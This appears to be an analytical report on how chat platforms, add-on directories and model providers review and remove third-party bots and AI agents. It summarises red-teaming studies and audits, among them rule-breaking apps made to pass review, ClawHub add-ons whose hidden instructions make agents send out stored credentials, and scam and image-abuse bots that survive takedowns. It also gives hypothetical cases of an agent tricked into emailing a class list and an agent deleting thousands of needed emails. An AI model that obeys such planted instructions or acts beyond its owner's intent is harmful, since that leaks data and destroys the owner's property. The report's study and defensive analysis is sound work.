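Automating the test would help. At one cent per exchange, 3,000 exchanges cost $30, and a second AI model can check the replies. But if that model wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, someone still has to separate about 30 false alarms from the three expected real failures.

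The formula also assumes that the test resembles ordinary use. Reviewers can raise *p* by asking questions likely to cause trouble. But some failures occur only in circumstances that the test doesn't include, such as a very long conversation. For those, *p* is zero during the review, and more exchanges of the same kind won't reveal them.

### Changes after approval

A developer can change a bot's instructions or model after the bot passes review, and the directory's operator may not notice. Even an honest developer may have to replace a model that its provider has retired, and the bot may then fail tests it passed before.

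Slack controls part of this by locking an approved app's settings. The developer can't add permissions, or change the web address to which Slack sends messages, until reviewers approve the change. That can take up to six weeks, though Slack tries to handle small edits faster. The lock stops a harmless app from gaining access to private channels without review, but the developer can still change the program at the approved address. Slack requires developers to resubmit an app after any substantial change to what it does, and may delist the app if they don't, but it has to notice the change first. It runs regular audits, and sometimes tries to break into an app to test its security.

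Discord can ask about changes again when bots reapply each year for access to sensitive data, but only bots above a certain size have to reapply.

A directory could also repeat its own test, and monthly tests would catch a blatant change about two weeks after it was made, on average. They could still miss rare failures, because at 50 exchanges a month the directory would need five years to reach 3,000 exchanges.

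### The voice-app experiment

The most direct evidence on how well reviewers catch rule-breaking comes from voice assistants. Third-party apps for Amazon's Alexa and Google Assistant worked much like hosted bots. The assistant passed a user's words to the developer's program, which ran on a server that reviewers couldn't inspect. *Dangerous Skills Got Certified* (Cheng, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers deliberately built apps that broke Amazon's and Google's rules and submitted them for approval between April 2019 and July 2020.

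The team made the violations easy to find. Many of the apps stopped after a single answer, and others asked for personal information in their first sentence. Each app broke one of 55 rules, for example by advertising to children or collecting their names. Some carried a warning that they contained rule-breaking content for testing. Five security researchers confirmed the violations. Once an app had passed review, the team removed the offending content.

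| | Submitted | Eventually approved |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, general | 115 | 115 (100%) |
| Amazon, for children | 119 | 119 (100%) |
| Google, general | 201 | 104 (52%) |
| Google, for children | 180 | 44 (24%) |

Amazon's review was slightly better than its 100% approval rate suggests. It approved 193 of the 234 apps (82%) at the first attempt and rejected 41, mostly over privacy. The researchers then made the violations in the rejected apps harder to find in a short test, and all 41 passed, 38 of them on the second attempt. The same approach didn't work on 233 of the Google apps.

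Cheng and colleagues concluded that the main weakness was how little testing was done by the reviewers, who usually tried fewer than three exchanges with an app. Even three exchanges would have only a 27% chance of catching a violation that appears in one answer out of ten. Amazon also relied heavily on a form where developers declared what their apps did. When one children's app asked for names, the tester, whether a person or a program, entered full names, and Amazon approved the app anyway.

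Amazon's decisions were also inconsistent. It twice rejected an app with hateful content, citing a different rule each time, and then approved it with the same content. It also approved 20 rule-breaking apps that a single account had submitted within ten minutes.

Neither company required a new review when a developer changed the back end. Lentzsch and colleagues analysed 90,194 Alexa apps in *Hey Alexa, is this Skill Safe?* (2021). They too found that developers could change the code after approval, as The Hacker News reported in *ALERT* (2021).

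These results are now old, and Amazon told Cheng's team that it had added checks. Some evidence also suggests that Amazon's reviewers caught visible defects. *SkillScanner* (2023) describes a tool for finding rule violations in the code of Alexa apps. Among 93 published apps, it found 14 whose code lacked a privacy policy or had an invalid name. The published versions did not have these problems, possibly because Amazon had first rejected the apps. Such defects are much easier for reviewers to find than problems with what an app will say in later conversations.

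### Custom GPTs

OpenAI was in a better position to review custom GPTs because it stored each one's instructions and ran the model itself. It used both automated and manual review to check GPTs before they appeared in its store. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested how well the published GPTs followed OpenAI's rules.

Researchers searched the GPT Store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacker" and "homework", and ended up with 782 GPTs. OpenAI's rules banned GPTs devoted to romantic companionship, and banned using GPTs to invade people's privacy or cheat in academic work. For each GPT, an AI model read the description and wrote five direct requests to break the relevant rule, without tricks or role-play. A model then judged the replies. On 40 exchanges that a person had also labelled, its judgments almost always matched the person's.

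Of the 782 GPTs, 459 (58.7%) broke a rule at least once. The share was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic GPTs and 7.4% for cybersecurity GPTs.

The researchers looked for GPTs in areas where they expected violations, so the 58.7% isn't an estimate for the whole store. They also counted a GPT as non-compliant if any of its five replies broke a rule. By the formula above, a GPT that breaks a rule in 16% of its replies would fail this test 58% of the time.

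The categories failed for different reasons. OpenAI could have found many of the romantic GPTs without a long test, by searching for "girlfriend". It had a rule against them but apparently wasn't enforcing it.

A stricter review of individual GPTs would have done less to prevent cheating. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested OpenAI's ordinary models, they found that most of the violations came from the models themselves, though customisation tended to make the violations worse. If OpenAI removed an essay-writing GPT from the store, a student could still ask ordinary ChatGPT for the essay, so OpenAI would have to change the model to prevent that.

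The number of chats a GPT had was almost unrelated to whether it followed the rules, so a directory can't rely on popularity instead of testing.

### ClawHub

Reviewers can see much more of an add-on for OpenClaw than of a hosted bot, because an add-on is a bundle of files that anyone can download from ClawHub and read. The files are mostly written instructions for the agent, and sometimes include scripts.

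In early 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 add-ons then on ClawHub and found that 341 were malicious. Of these, 335 appeared to come from one campaign. They had professional-looking descriptions and posed as tools such as cryptocurrency trackers or YouTube summarisers, but told users to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. One of the other six posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

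OpenClaw responded in February by scanning add-ons with VirusTotal, a Google-owned service that combines the results of dozens of antivirus programs. According to The Hacker News, ClawHub looked up each add-on's digital fingerprint in VirusTotal's database, and VirusTotal analysed the files if there was no match. ClawHub automatically approved add-ons judged harmless, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned everything daily. OpenClaw warned that the scans were "not a silver bullet", because a cleverly hidden instruction to the agent might get past them.

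ClawHub later added its own system, ClawScan, in which an AI model weighs the results of several scanners along with information such as where an add-on came from. But in June, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported five malicious add-ons that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two installed software that stole data from Macs, using much the same approach as the campaign Koi had exposed. Another exploited a limit on what scanners process. The last two made money for their publishers, one by steering users' financial decisions and the other by pooling cryptocurrency from many agents to profit from the launch of a new token.

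OpenClaw deleted the five add-ons and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. One add-on was still available to download in mid-May, although another security company had publicly exposed it in March. Unit 42 doesn't say how many add-ons it examined, so its five cases don't show how often the scans fail.

### How good the scanners are

The scanners rarely agree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three of them on 67,453 add-ons that were public on 31 May. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware, and a second scanner looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, checks an add-on's instructions for risks such as asking for more power than it needs. Several of the researchers work for NVIDIA and others for the OpenClaw Foundation, so they were partly studying their own tools.

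At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the add-ons, but all three flagged only 0.69%. If ClawHub had blocked everything that any scanner flagged, it would have lost more than half its catalogue. If it had blocked only what all three flagged, it would have let through at least 192 of the 206 add-ons that ClawScan judged malicious, because SkillSpector had flagged only 14 of them.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners look for different things. Xiong and Zhang checked how often the scanners were right by having two people with security experience judge 180 add-ons without seeing the scanners' results. The sample came from 276 add-ons whose files exactly matched an archived copy. The reviewers flagged an add-on if it raised a definite concern that deserved human attention, even if it wasn't malicious.

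The best scanner, which used a language model, caught an estimated 61% of the pool's add-ons that deserved a flag. VirusTotal caught 25%, and the scanner that searched for patterns caught 22%. The published rates imply that all three together caught about 65%, barely more than the best one. They also imply that about four in ten of the add-ons the three flagged didn't deserve a flag. The pool was small and not a random sample of ClawHub, so these rates may not hold for the whole directory. Still, they suggest that adding more scanners wouldn't remove the need for human reviewers.

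### Why the percentages differ

Published estimates of the share of ClawHub add-ons that are dangerous range from under 1% to more than a third. The security company Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the add-ons it analysed in the first weeks, according to Unit 42. Another analysis, reported by The Hacker News, found serious security flaws in 7.1% of add-ons.

| Source | Date in 2026 | Add-ons examined | Result |
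|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | Early February | Not stated | About 17% malicious |
| Koi | Early February | 2,857 | 11.9% malicious |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 | About 7.7% malicious |
| Analysis in The Hacker News | February | 3,984 | 7.1% exposed credentials |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | 0.3% malicious, 37.8% suspicious |

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The 7.1% are add-ons that expose passwords or keys, which a developer can do through carelessness. ClawScan's "suspicious" label is broader still, covering add-ons that someone should review before trusting them, and that can include an honest tool with a vague description. Koc and colleagues give the example of a Roku TV controller by a known OpenClaw maintainer, which ClawScan labeled suspicious because its description didn't properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands.

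The directory also grew very quickly. Even if all 824 malicious add-ons that Koi had found by mid-February had still been there at the end of May, they would have made up only 1.2% of the total, and ClawHub had removed many of them by then. The 0.3% is therefore compatible with Koi's much higher figures, but it leaves out whatever ClawScan missed.

A single attacker can greatly change the percentage. Without one large campaign, Koi's first audit would have found six malicious add-ons, or about 0.2% instead of 11.9%. The higher figure mostly reflects how many copies one group uploaded, so it is a poor measure of how often independent developers publish something malicious. Downloads would matter more to users than listings, since a malicious add-on that nobody installs does no harm.

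### Readable files and hidden back ends

Because add-ons are files, ClawHub can tell when a developer changes one. It can also rescan the whole directory whenever someone discovers a new kind of attack, and outsiders such as Koi can check its work without asking permission. Top.gg can't do any of this with a hosted bot's back end.

A reviewer who reads an add-on's files still can't be sure it is safe. Xiong and Zhang found signs of sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the add-ons whose text they could analyse. Most useful add-ons need such powers, so a reviewer has to judge whether they fit the add-on's purpose. The effect of the instructions also depends on the agent that follows them. An instruction to delete old files may be harmless on a machine where the agent must ask first, but disastrous where it can delete them without asking.

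An add-on can also depend on something outside its files. One add-on that Unit 42 reported gave advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Each time someone used it, it fetched a list of products from its publisher's website and told the agent to recommend them through referral links. The publisher could change the list at any time, so this part of the add-on was as hard to review as a bot's back end. ClawHub's daily scans would not detect such a change, because the files in the directory stayed the same.

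## Removing harmful bots after launch

When a platform reviews a bot before listing it, it has to predict how the bot will behave. Once the bot is running, the platform can respond to what it does and can cut it off without the developer's help. The difficulty is finding the harmful bots and keeping them from coming back.

### From warning labels to bans

Platforms find harmful bots through user reports and the platforms' own searches. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* describes using AI, human moderators and user reports to moderate public content. Anyone who reports content as illegal under the Act must give a name, contact details and an explanation. Telegram may stop processing reports from people who repeatedly send unfounded ones. These rules make it harder to get a rival's bot removed with false reports, but having to give a name may deter victims who want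 to stay anonymous.

Telegram says it always prefers the least restrictive measure that will work. Its systems can impose some limits automatically, but a human moderator has to approve any critical restriction. The main measures available to a platform are:

| Measure | What changes | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Warning label | Users see a warning on the bot | The bot and all its access |
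| Cutting a permission | The bot can no longer do one kind of thing | The rest of its access |
| Revoking the token | The platform refuses all requests made with it | The bot's account, if the platform issues a new token |
| Deleting the bot's account | The bot loses its username and its place in every chat | Her own account and her other bots |
| Banning the developer | She loses her account and can't run bots from it | The back end, the stored data and the option of a new account |

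Removing a permission works well when an honest developer's agent has a fault. If a homework bot on Discord starts deleting classmates' messages by mistake, the group's managers can remove its permission to delete messages without waiting for the company to act, and still use the bot to answer questions. A warning label suits doubtful cases, but it only helps if people read it and take it seriously.

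### Revoking a token

Suppose the homework bot can also send email, and someone has tricked it into sending the class list to strangers. If Telegram revokes the token, the bot can no longer read new messages on Telegram or post or delete anything there. But the student's program is still running on a rented server, with the messages it stored, the key to the AI model and access to her calendar and email. If it sends emails on a schedule, it will keep sending them, and if she also connected it to Discord, it will keep running there with a different token.

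Losing Telegram may make even less difference to an OpenClaw agent, which can start work without anyone writing to it. It could even make the agent harder to stop, because an owner who normally controls it from Telegram would need to use another chat app, OpenClaw's browser interface or the computer itself. A platform could reduce this risk by first cutting the bot off from everyone except its owner.

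Revocation works much better against a stolen bot token. A thief who has only the token loses all access to the bot, while the developer can get a new token and keep running it.

### Scams and underground bots on Telegram

The study by Tsuchiya and colleagues gives a rough idea of how many bots might need such measures. The researchers collected 32,071 bots between May and August 2024, mostly by following links through 809 million public messages. They sent each bot two standard commands, /start and /help, and waited five seconds for a reply. In 1,331 cases they received Telegram's warning that many users had reported the account as a scam or a fake.

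The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o sort the bots into nine categories by purpose, using each bot's name, description, commands and replies, as well as messages that linked to it. GPT-4o put 11,206 bots in finance, by far the largest category, and 1,539 (5%) in "underground", which covers cybercrime, stolen data and adult content.

The study also reports that 4% of the bots were involved in fraud, counting only the 1,331 that carried Telegram's scam warning. That figure depends on what users reported and what Telegram chose to label. It is probably too low, since Telegram may have deleted other scam bots before the researchers found them. It also can't be added to the 5%, because an underground bot can carry a scam warning too.

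The 5% figure is less certain. The researchers compared GPT-4o's labels for 100 random bots with labels that two people had agreed on. The agreement score was 0.73, where 1 would be perfect, and the two people had scored 0.67 with each other. But the two people and GPT-4o each put only one of the 100 bots in the underground category, so the comparison shows little about how well the model recognises underground bots. The category also mixes crimes with adult content that may be legal.

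The sample leaves out private channels, where underground bots are probably more common, and over-represents bots that people advertise. The ten channels that mentioned the most bots accounted for 42% of finance bots, and nine of the ten existed to promote such bots. The percentages describe bots that people linked to in public in 2024, and are weak evidence of which bots people used most.

### Advice for moderators

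Tsuchiya and colleagues make four recommendations to moderators and police. The first is to look at a bot's commands and the messages that mention it, because many bots have no description. Commands for payments and referrals are a useful clue. Among finance bots with a scam warning, 71% had payment commands, compared with 25% of all finance bots that listed their commands.

That clue isn't strong enough to justify automatic removal. About 10% of finance bots carried a scam warning. If the same is true of those that supplied a command list, the share of finance bots with payment commands that carry a warning is

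0.10 × 0.71 / 0.25 ≈ 28%

A moderator who checked only these bots would see most of the labelled scams, but about seven in ten of these bots have no warning. Some may be undetected scams, and others may be honest shops or wallets.

The second recommendation is to use a bot's language to decide where to look, since it may indicate where the bot's users live. This seems the weakest of the four, because many bots with English descriptions serve people who speak other languages, and a bot's language doesn't show whether it is harmful.

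Grouping similar bots, the third recommendation, is more promising because scam bots often don't last long. For the median finance bot, nine days passed between the first and last message that mentioned it. Among bots with identical descriptions, 385 had a username within one or two characters of another's, so a moderator who finds one can quickly find the rest.

The researchers also suggest that Telegram lower its limit of 20 bots per person, or freeze all of a user's bots when it flags one. Freezing them all would be fast, but a mistaken flag could disable 19 other harmless bots. It would also penalize the wrong person if the flagged bot were one of Telegram's newer managed bots, whose registered owner may never have seen the bot's program. In that case, Telegram would have to freeze the manager's bots instead.

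Finally, moderators can follow links from a harmful bot to related channels. Ten channels advertised 4,674 finance bots between them, so Telegram could check a large share of such bots by starting with a few channels.

### Bots that make sexual images without consent

Some Telegram bots take an ordinary photo of a real person and return a fake sexual image or video. Jarvis's *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns* reports that in 2024 WIRED found at least 50 bots that claimed to do this, which together displayed more than 4 million monthly users. The user numbers are Telegram's own, and someone who used three of the bots would be counted three times. OECD's *Telegram AI Bots Misused for Creating Deepfake Nudes* (2024) lists the case as an AI incident that harmed women and children.

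Image-abuse bots are a hard case because their users get what they want and have little reason to report them, while the women in the photos may not know that the bots exist. The victim of a scam bot, by contrast, is usually its user, who may be angry enough to complain.

Automated checks of images have gaps too. Since 2018, Telegram has compared public images with a database of digital fingerprints of known child abuse material. A newly generated image won't match anything in it. The bot that made the image also usually delivers it in a private chat, while the moderation described in Telegram's EU guidance covers public content.

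The bots are easier to recognise, because their menus show what they do. B.T.'s *Chatbots på Telegram kan lave seksuelt materiale med få klik* (2026) reports that the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar found 36 of them, including one that offered 165 video scenarios. Six disappeared during the study. Afterwards, the organisation reported all 36 to Telegram for breaking its rules and Danish criminal law. The study shows that an outside group could find dozens of these bots that Telegram had left running. The six disappearances don't show how Telegram responds to reports, because they happened before the organisation reported the bots.

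Telegram's guidance bans the "non-consensual publication of sexual materials", and the company says it removes millions of pieces of content that break its rules. But it has sometimes acted only under public pressure. *AI bot on Telegram allegedly fuels gender-based abuse* (Maiberg, 2025) described a bot with more than 150,000 monthly users. Telegram asked for the bot's name and removed it only after the article appeared.

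The word "publication" may also cause difficulty, because a bot that sends an image to one user hasn't obviously published it. Telegram calls its list of banned content illustrative, so it can remove these bots anyway. A rule against making such images would still be clearer, and would let a moderator act against a bot based on its menu, without finding an image it had produced. Jarvis similarly recommends that Telegram treat these bots as a separate category of abuse instead of relying on reports of pornography.

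### How operators survive removals

Jarvis investigated the bots for the Centre for Information Resilience, a research organisation, over two weeks in June 2026. He examined public menus, posts, payment prompts and linked websites without uploading any photos. Many bots had names ending in numbers such as 34, 35 and 36, which he took as a sign that operators were replacing bots as Telegram removed them. That is plausible, though an operator could also run several numbered copies at once.

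Some bots told users to save the address of a permanent website, which could send them to a replacement if Telegram removed the bot. Many bots also gave users free credits for recruiting others, so old customers helped rebuild the audience.

Bots that seemed separate had the same menus, prices and error messages. Jarvis suggests that some operators are probably resellers, who collect payment on Telegram and pass each request to a larger service that makes the images.

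When Telegram deletes such a bot, the operator may still have the program, the record of customers' credits, the website, the payment system and the image supplier. The operator can register a replacement by choosing a new name and exchanging a few messages with BotFather.

A simple model shows how much these backup routes matter. Suppose a bot gains *g* users a day, Telegram removes it every *T* days, and each removal costs the operator a fraction *f* of the audience. The operator replaces the bot immediately. If *U* is the number of users just before a removal, (1 − *f*)*U* remain afterwards, and the new bot gains *gT* more before the next one. The audience stops growing when these add up to *U* again:

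*U* = (1 − *f*)*U* + *gT*, so *U* = *gT* / *f*

The table uses invented figures for an operator who gains 1,000 users a day.

| Time between removals | Users lost at each removal | Audience just before a removal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 20% | 150,000 |
| 30 days | 80% | 37,500 |
| 7 days | 20% | 35,000 |
| 7 days | 80% | 8,750 |

Cutting off the backup routes, so that each removal loses the bot 80% of its users instead of 20%, reduces the audience as much as removing the bot four times as often. Stopping the referral schemes also helps, because it lowers *g*. Nobody appears to have published real values for these quantities. A real bot's growth would also depend on its size, since more users can recruit more friends.

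The model also shows that removing individual bots has some effect. The operator loses some users with each removal, and a bot that Telegram never removed would keep growing. But removal has much less effect when everyone knows where to find the replacement.

Acting on the website alone can leave the bot running. Jarvis found that many of these services' websites were blocked in the UK while their Telegram bots still worked. A VPN, which routes a connection through another country, also got around the block in every case he tested.

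### Telegram's removal figures

Telegram blocked 43.5 million groups and channels in 2025, according to Ancell (2026) in *Durov deems GTA 6 less realistic as crime gangs don't use Telegram*. Telegram's own counter has since passed 24.7 million for 2026, including more than 390,000 groups and channels related to child abuse. The company doesn't give a figure for bots on the counter's page, so outsiders can't tell from it how many bots Telegram removes.

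Even a count of deleted bots wouldn't show how many operators had left. An operator who replaced the same bot 36 times would add 36 removals to the total without leaving. Something similar may be happening with channels. Antipov (2026), in *43,5 миллиона удаленных каналов*, reported that the monitoring organisation Open Measures had found cybercriminals rebranding after Telegram's purges instead of leaving.

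More useful figures would be how long harmful bots run before Telegram removes them, how many users they have by then, and how many return within a month. Telegram already has records for the first two. To measure the third, it would have to recognise replacement bots, which it would have to do anyway to keep their operators out.

### Operators, payments and promoters

Telegram is in a good position to act on payments because it runs one of the main payment systems. It requires bots to charge for digital goods in Stars, and ISD's *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found that most nudify bots on Telegram accept Stars. Telegram can therefore see which bots earn Stars and which accounts own those bots. If it withheld a banned bot's earnings, the operator would lose money as well as a username.

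Some operators also take cryptocurrency or send buyers to outside payment pages, and more would probably do so if Telegram withheld Stars. Buying would still become less convenient, since people can get Stars through Apple's and Google's app stores. Investigators can also use shared wallet addresses and checkout pages to help connect bots with different names.

Telegram could also suspend accounts that repeatedly advertise image-abuse bots, even when each link leads to a different bot. Affiliates who promote these bots can earn commissions of up to 40%, according to The Decoder's *Nudifying bots, deepfakes, and automated archives*. The article covers AI Forensics' *Harassment as Infrastructure* (2026), which analysed 2.8 million messages from 16 groups and channels in Italy and Spain. It found that nearly 25,000 users were involved in networks that spread or sold intimate images without consent,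 and that bots added synthetic ones.

A platform that acts on bots as a group may include some that are unrelated to the others. Thousands of harmless Discord bots run on MEE6's software or start from the same templates, so they too may have identical menus and error messages. Similar wording is a good reason for a moderator to look more closely. A shared payment account or backup website is much better evidence that two bots belong to the same operation, and Telegram should have such evidence before it bans an operator.

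Even then, a banned operator can return with another phone number. Prosecution is harder to escape, and Telegram may now help with it in more cases. According to Open Terms Archive's *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism*, the company may disclose a suspect's phone number and IP address if it receives a valid judicial order in a case involving crimes that break its terms. Its earlier policy allowed this only for terror suspects.

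Telegram can't shut down an operator's website or image supplier, so removing the whole operation also depends on hosting companies, outside payment firms and the businesses that supply the models.

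## Agents outside the platforms' reach, and who else could act

A platform can review, slow down or delete a bot only if it knows the bot exists, and doing so prevents harm only if the harmful act passes through the platform. Many agents built by small developers fail one of these conditions.

### What platform checks miss

| Kind of agent | Why the checks miss it | What the platform can still do |
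|---|---|---|
| Bots below a review threshold | Discord reviews access to sensitive data only for bots that more than 10,000 users can see | Revoke the token after a complaint |
| Internal workplace apps | Slack's Marketplace review and its 2025 rate limit cover apps that developers distribute to other companies | Revoke the token, or leave it to the workspace's administrators |
| Agents that run an ordinary user account, against the rules | The account has no bot label and no list of permissions | Ban the account, if it can tell that a program is running it |
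| Agents on open or self-hosted networks | The platform carries none of their messages | Nothing |
| Agents that use chat only to take orders | They act by email, in a browser or by running code | Cut off the orders, but not the actions |

Discord and Slack have chosen to leave gaps in their review of small bots and internal apps. Discord could review every bot that reads messages, and Slack could review every internal app, but they would have to pay people to look at many harmless programs. Both companies can still revoke an unreviewed program's token, but they have little reason to look at the program until someone complains.

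An agent that runs an ordinary account is harder to find. Other people in the chat see a name and a photo, and the agent can read and write whatever its owner can. The platform has to infer from the account's behaviour that a program is controlling it, which is easier when the account spams thousands of strangers than when it answers a dozen friends. Stricter rules for official bots could make this worse, since developers who want to avoid review would have more reason not to register.

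Platforms can also go to court. Melcher, Culp and Harned warn developers in *Building Responsible AI Agents* that platforms are already suing AI companies over unauthorised access, and that some may object to an agent even if its user has authorised it. Lawsuits are a serious threat to a company, but few platforms would bother to sue a student.

On an open network such as Matrix, anyone can run a chat server and decide which bots to allow on it, so no company can shut a bot out everywhere. Other networks have an operator that is not one of the chat platforms. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 2.8 million agents signed up by late February 2026 (De Mooy, 2026, *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*). De Mooy cites an analysis that found that 93% of posts got no replies and that there were 88 agents for every human owner. That ratio would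 mean only about 32,000 owners, which is still more than twice the number of developers that Edu and colleagues counted on Top.gg.

OpenClaw agents often fall into the last row of the table. Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules* lists email management and web browsing as typical tasks. Suppose an owner writes "clear out my inbox" on Telegram, and the agent deletes 4,000 emails, including some he needed. Telegram carried the order and the agent's report that it had finished, but the agent sent the delete commands directly from the owner's computer to his email service. The email service could do more than Telegram to limit the damage, for instance by keeping deleted mail for 30 days.

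### How fast coverage shrinks

These gaps multiply. Suppose there are 1,000 agents, each of which will do one harmful thing. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Of these agents, 80% use a platform's official API, and 10% of those are above the threshold for review. For half of the agents that remain, the harmful act passes through the platform. The number of agents that the platform both reviews and could stop is

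1,000 × 0.80 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 40

That is 4% of the total. The threshold is the main reason coverage is so low, since coverage would still be under 9% if 95% of agents used official APIs and 90% of the harmful acts passed through the platform.

Counting users instead of agents gives a very different answer, because the agents above the threshold are the popular ones.

| Group | Agents | Users of each | Total users |
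|---|---|---|---|
| Official API, above the threshold | 80 | 50,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Official API, below the threshold | 720 | 500 | 360,000 |
| No official API | 200 | 200 | 40,000 |
| All | 1,000 | | 4,400,000 |

The 80 large bots have 91% of the 4.4 million users. The platform could stop the harmful act for half of these bots, which have 2 million users, or 45% of the total.

Now suppose the platform drops the threshold and reviews all 800 bots on its official API. Its coverage of agents rises from 4% to 40%, but its coverage of users rises only from 45% to 50%. Reviewing ten times as many bots adds little to its coverage of users, and by that measure Discord's decision to concentrate on large bots looks sensible.

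The better measure depends on the harm. If a bot gives dangerous medical advice, the damage grows with its number of users. But a personal agent with one user can send a company's customer list to a stranger, and the people on the list aren't its users. The victims of an image-abuse bot aren't its users either. For harms like these, counting users makes thresholds look better than they are.

The example also assumes that large and small agents are equally likely to do harm through the platform. Personal agents probably do more of their harm elsewhere, by email or on their owners' computers, so abolishing the threshold might help even less than the example suggests. Covering an agent also doesn't guarantee that the platform will stop it. The experiment with voice apps showed that reviewers can approve an app that breaks the rules in its first sentence.

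### Other control points

Four other kinds of company could set conditions for the agents that platforms miss, though none of them covers every agent.

| Control point | What it sees | Whom it covers | How easily someone can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, tool requests and the model's replies | Agents of any size, on any chat app, that use its models | Easily, with another provider or a model on the developer's own computer |
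| Hosting firm | In principle, everything on the server | Agents on rented servers | Easily, with another host or a home computer |
| Payment service | Who pays whom, and how much | Agents that charge money | Fairly easily, though customers may not follow |
| App store | The chat app, and any bot a reviewer opens in it | Chat platforms, and their bots indirectly | With difficulty for the platform, though people can also chat in a browser |

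Unlike the others, a hosting firm could stop the homework bot's whole program by shutting down its server. That would also stop any emails the bot kept sending after Telegram revoked its token. But hosts have good reasons not to read their customers' files, so they would usually need a complaint before acting. The student could also move a copy of the program to another host.

Payment services reach far fewer agents, because they have no hold over a free homework bot or a personal agent.

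### What model providers can see

A model provider sees a bot with three users in as much detail as one with three million. It also sees internal apps, agents on unofficial accounts, and agents that take orders by chat and act elsewhere, as long as they use its models.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), in force since 12 November, applies to developers who use its API and to the people who use their products. A small developer's agent that uses the API is therefore subject to the same policy on Discord, on Telegram or in a terminal window. The policy has additional guidelines for consumer-facing chatbots and agents, for products that serve minors and for agentic use. Anthropic monitors for violations and may warn a user, slow their access or end it. It can also block some outputs as the model produces them.

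The provider still sees only what the back end sends. If the prompt contains the message "Yes, delete them", the provider can't easily tell whether the owner or someone else in the group wrote it. It sees the model's request for a deletion, but may not learn whether the program carried it out. When an agent uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of the agent's work. If the owner instead downloads an open-weight model, meaning one whose files are public, and runs it at home, no provider sees any of the agent's work.

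Only a few providers would need to cooperate, at least for well-known products, because the products in the index by Staufer and colleagues depend heavily on three providers. But one provider's mistake could disable many agents at once, and the index can't show how many small developers' agents run on local models.

### What model providers did about OpenClaw

In 2026, Anthropic and Google both restricted people who used OpenClaw, mainly because of cost and capacity. Many owners had connected it to a flat-rate subscription instead of paying for each request with an API key. According to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026), a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while a coding agent can generate thousands of requests.

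In February, Google abruptly restricted the accounts of people who had used OpenClaw with Antigravity, its coding tool. Business Today (2026) reported that Varun Mohan of Google DeepMind complained of a "massive increase in malicious usage". But according to VentureBeat, Google described the harm as these users overwhelming the system for other Antigravity customers. Some users said they had also lost access to their Google accounts. On 27 February, Google announced that it was restoring everyone's access. It kept the ban on using an Antigravity login with outside tools but, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), recommended an API key to people who wanted to use such tools with its models.

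Anthropic changed course several times:

- In late January it began identifying and blocking outside programs that used Claude subscriptions, according to PiunikaWeb.
- On 4 April it stopped letting subscribers use their plans' limits for OpenClaw. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher.
- In May it announced a separate monthly credit for outside agents, worth $20 to $200 depending on the plan, as VentureBeat reported.
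- On 15 June it paused that plan. Outside apps still draw on the ordinary subscription limits, according to OpenClaw's *Anthropic*, a guide to using Claude with the program.

OpenClaw's *OAuth*, a guide to logging in, adds that Anthropic's staff have said this use is allowed again. Anthropic's own terms, in *Legal and compliance*, are narrower. They forbid outside developers from offering a Claude login in their apps or routing their users' requests through a subscription, and Anthropic reserves the right to enforce this without notice. The two positions are compatible if each owner runs OpenClaw through Anthropic's unmodified program with their own login. The student with the homework bot would need an API key, because her bot answers other people's questions.

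An API key needn't cost her much. Providers charge per fragment of text, which is usually a little shorter than a word. If the bot answers 1,000 questions a month, taking in 3,000 fragments and producing 300 each time, it would cost about 45 cents a month with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $18 with Claude Opus 5.5 at the prices in OpenClaw's guide. Some subscribers now pay nothing extra for this amount of use, because Anthropic offers individual Max subscribers $100 or $200 a month to spend on their own apps and agents, according to its *Monthly API credits for Max and Team plans*. The restrictions mostly affected owners whose agents worked for hours at a time.

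These episodes show that a provider can often recognise which program is sending requests and can cut off many of that program's users at once. A provider could also do this for safety, for example by refusing requests from versions of OpenClaw with a serious security flaw. This would work less well against people who wanted to avoid the block, because providers recognise a program partly by what it reports about itself, and anyone can change an open-source program to report something else.

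Owners can also switch providers easily, as these episodes show. OpenClaw's guide to using Claude lists OpenAI, Qwen, MiniMax and GLM as alternatives with subscription-style plans. OpenAI welcomed outside tools while its competitors restricted them, and hired OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, in February. If one provider alone imposed a burdensome safety rule, its competitors could attract its users in the same way.

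Anthropic had also put legal pressure on the project itself, sending Steinberger a letter demanding that he rename the software and end any association with Claude. De Mooy presents this as a response to the project's security problems and observes that the project was "renamed, not contained". The new name did not affect the copies already running, but the demands she describes were about branding, so the episode is weak evidence of what a provider could achieve with a safety demand.

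### Apple's Guideline 4.7

Apple has no direct relationship with most bot developers, but it decides whether Telegram and Discord may offer their apps in its App Store. Guideline 4.7 of Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, as they stood in April 2026, allows an app to offer chatbots, mini apps, games and plug-ins that aren't built into it, but Apple tells the app's developer, "You are responsible for all such software offered in your app". Apple says it will reject the whole app if any of that software breaks any of the guidelines.

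The guideline has five further rules:

1. The software must follow Apple's privacy and payment rules. It must include a way to filter objectionable material, report content and block abusive users, and someone must respond to concerns promptly.
2. The app may not give the software access to the phone's own functions without Apple's permission.
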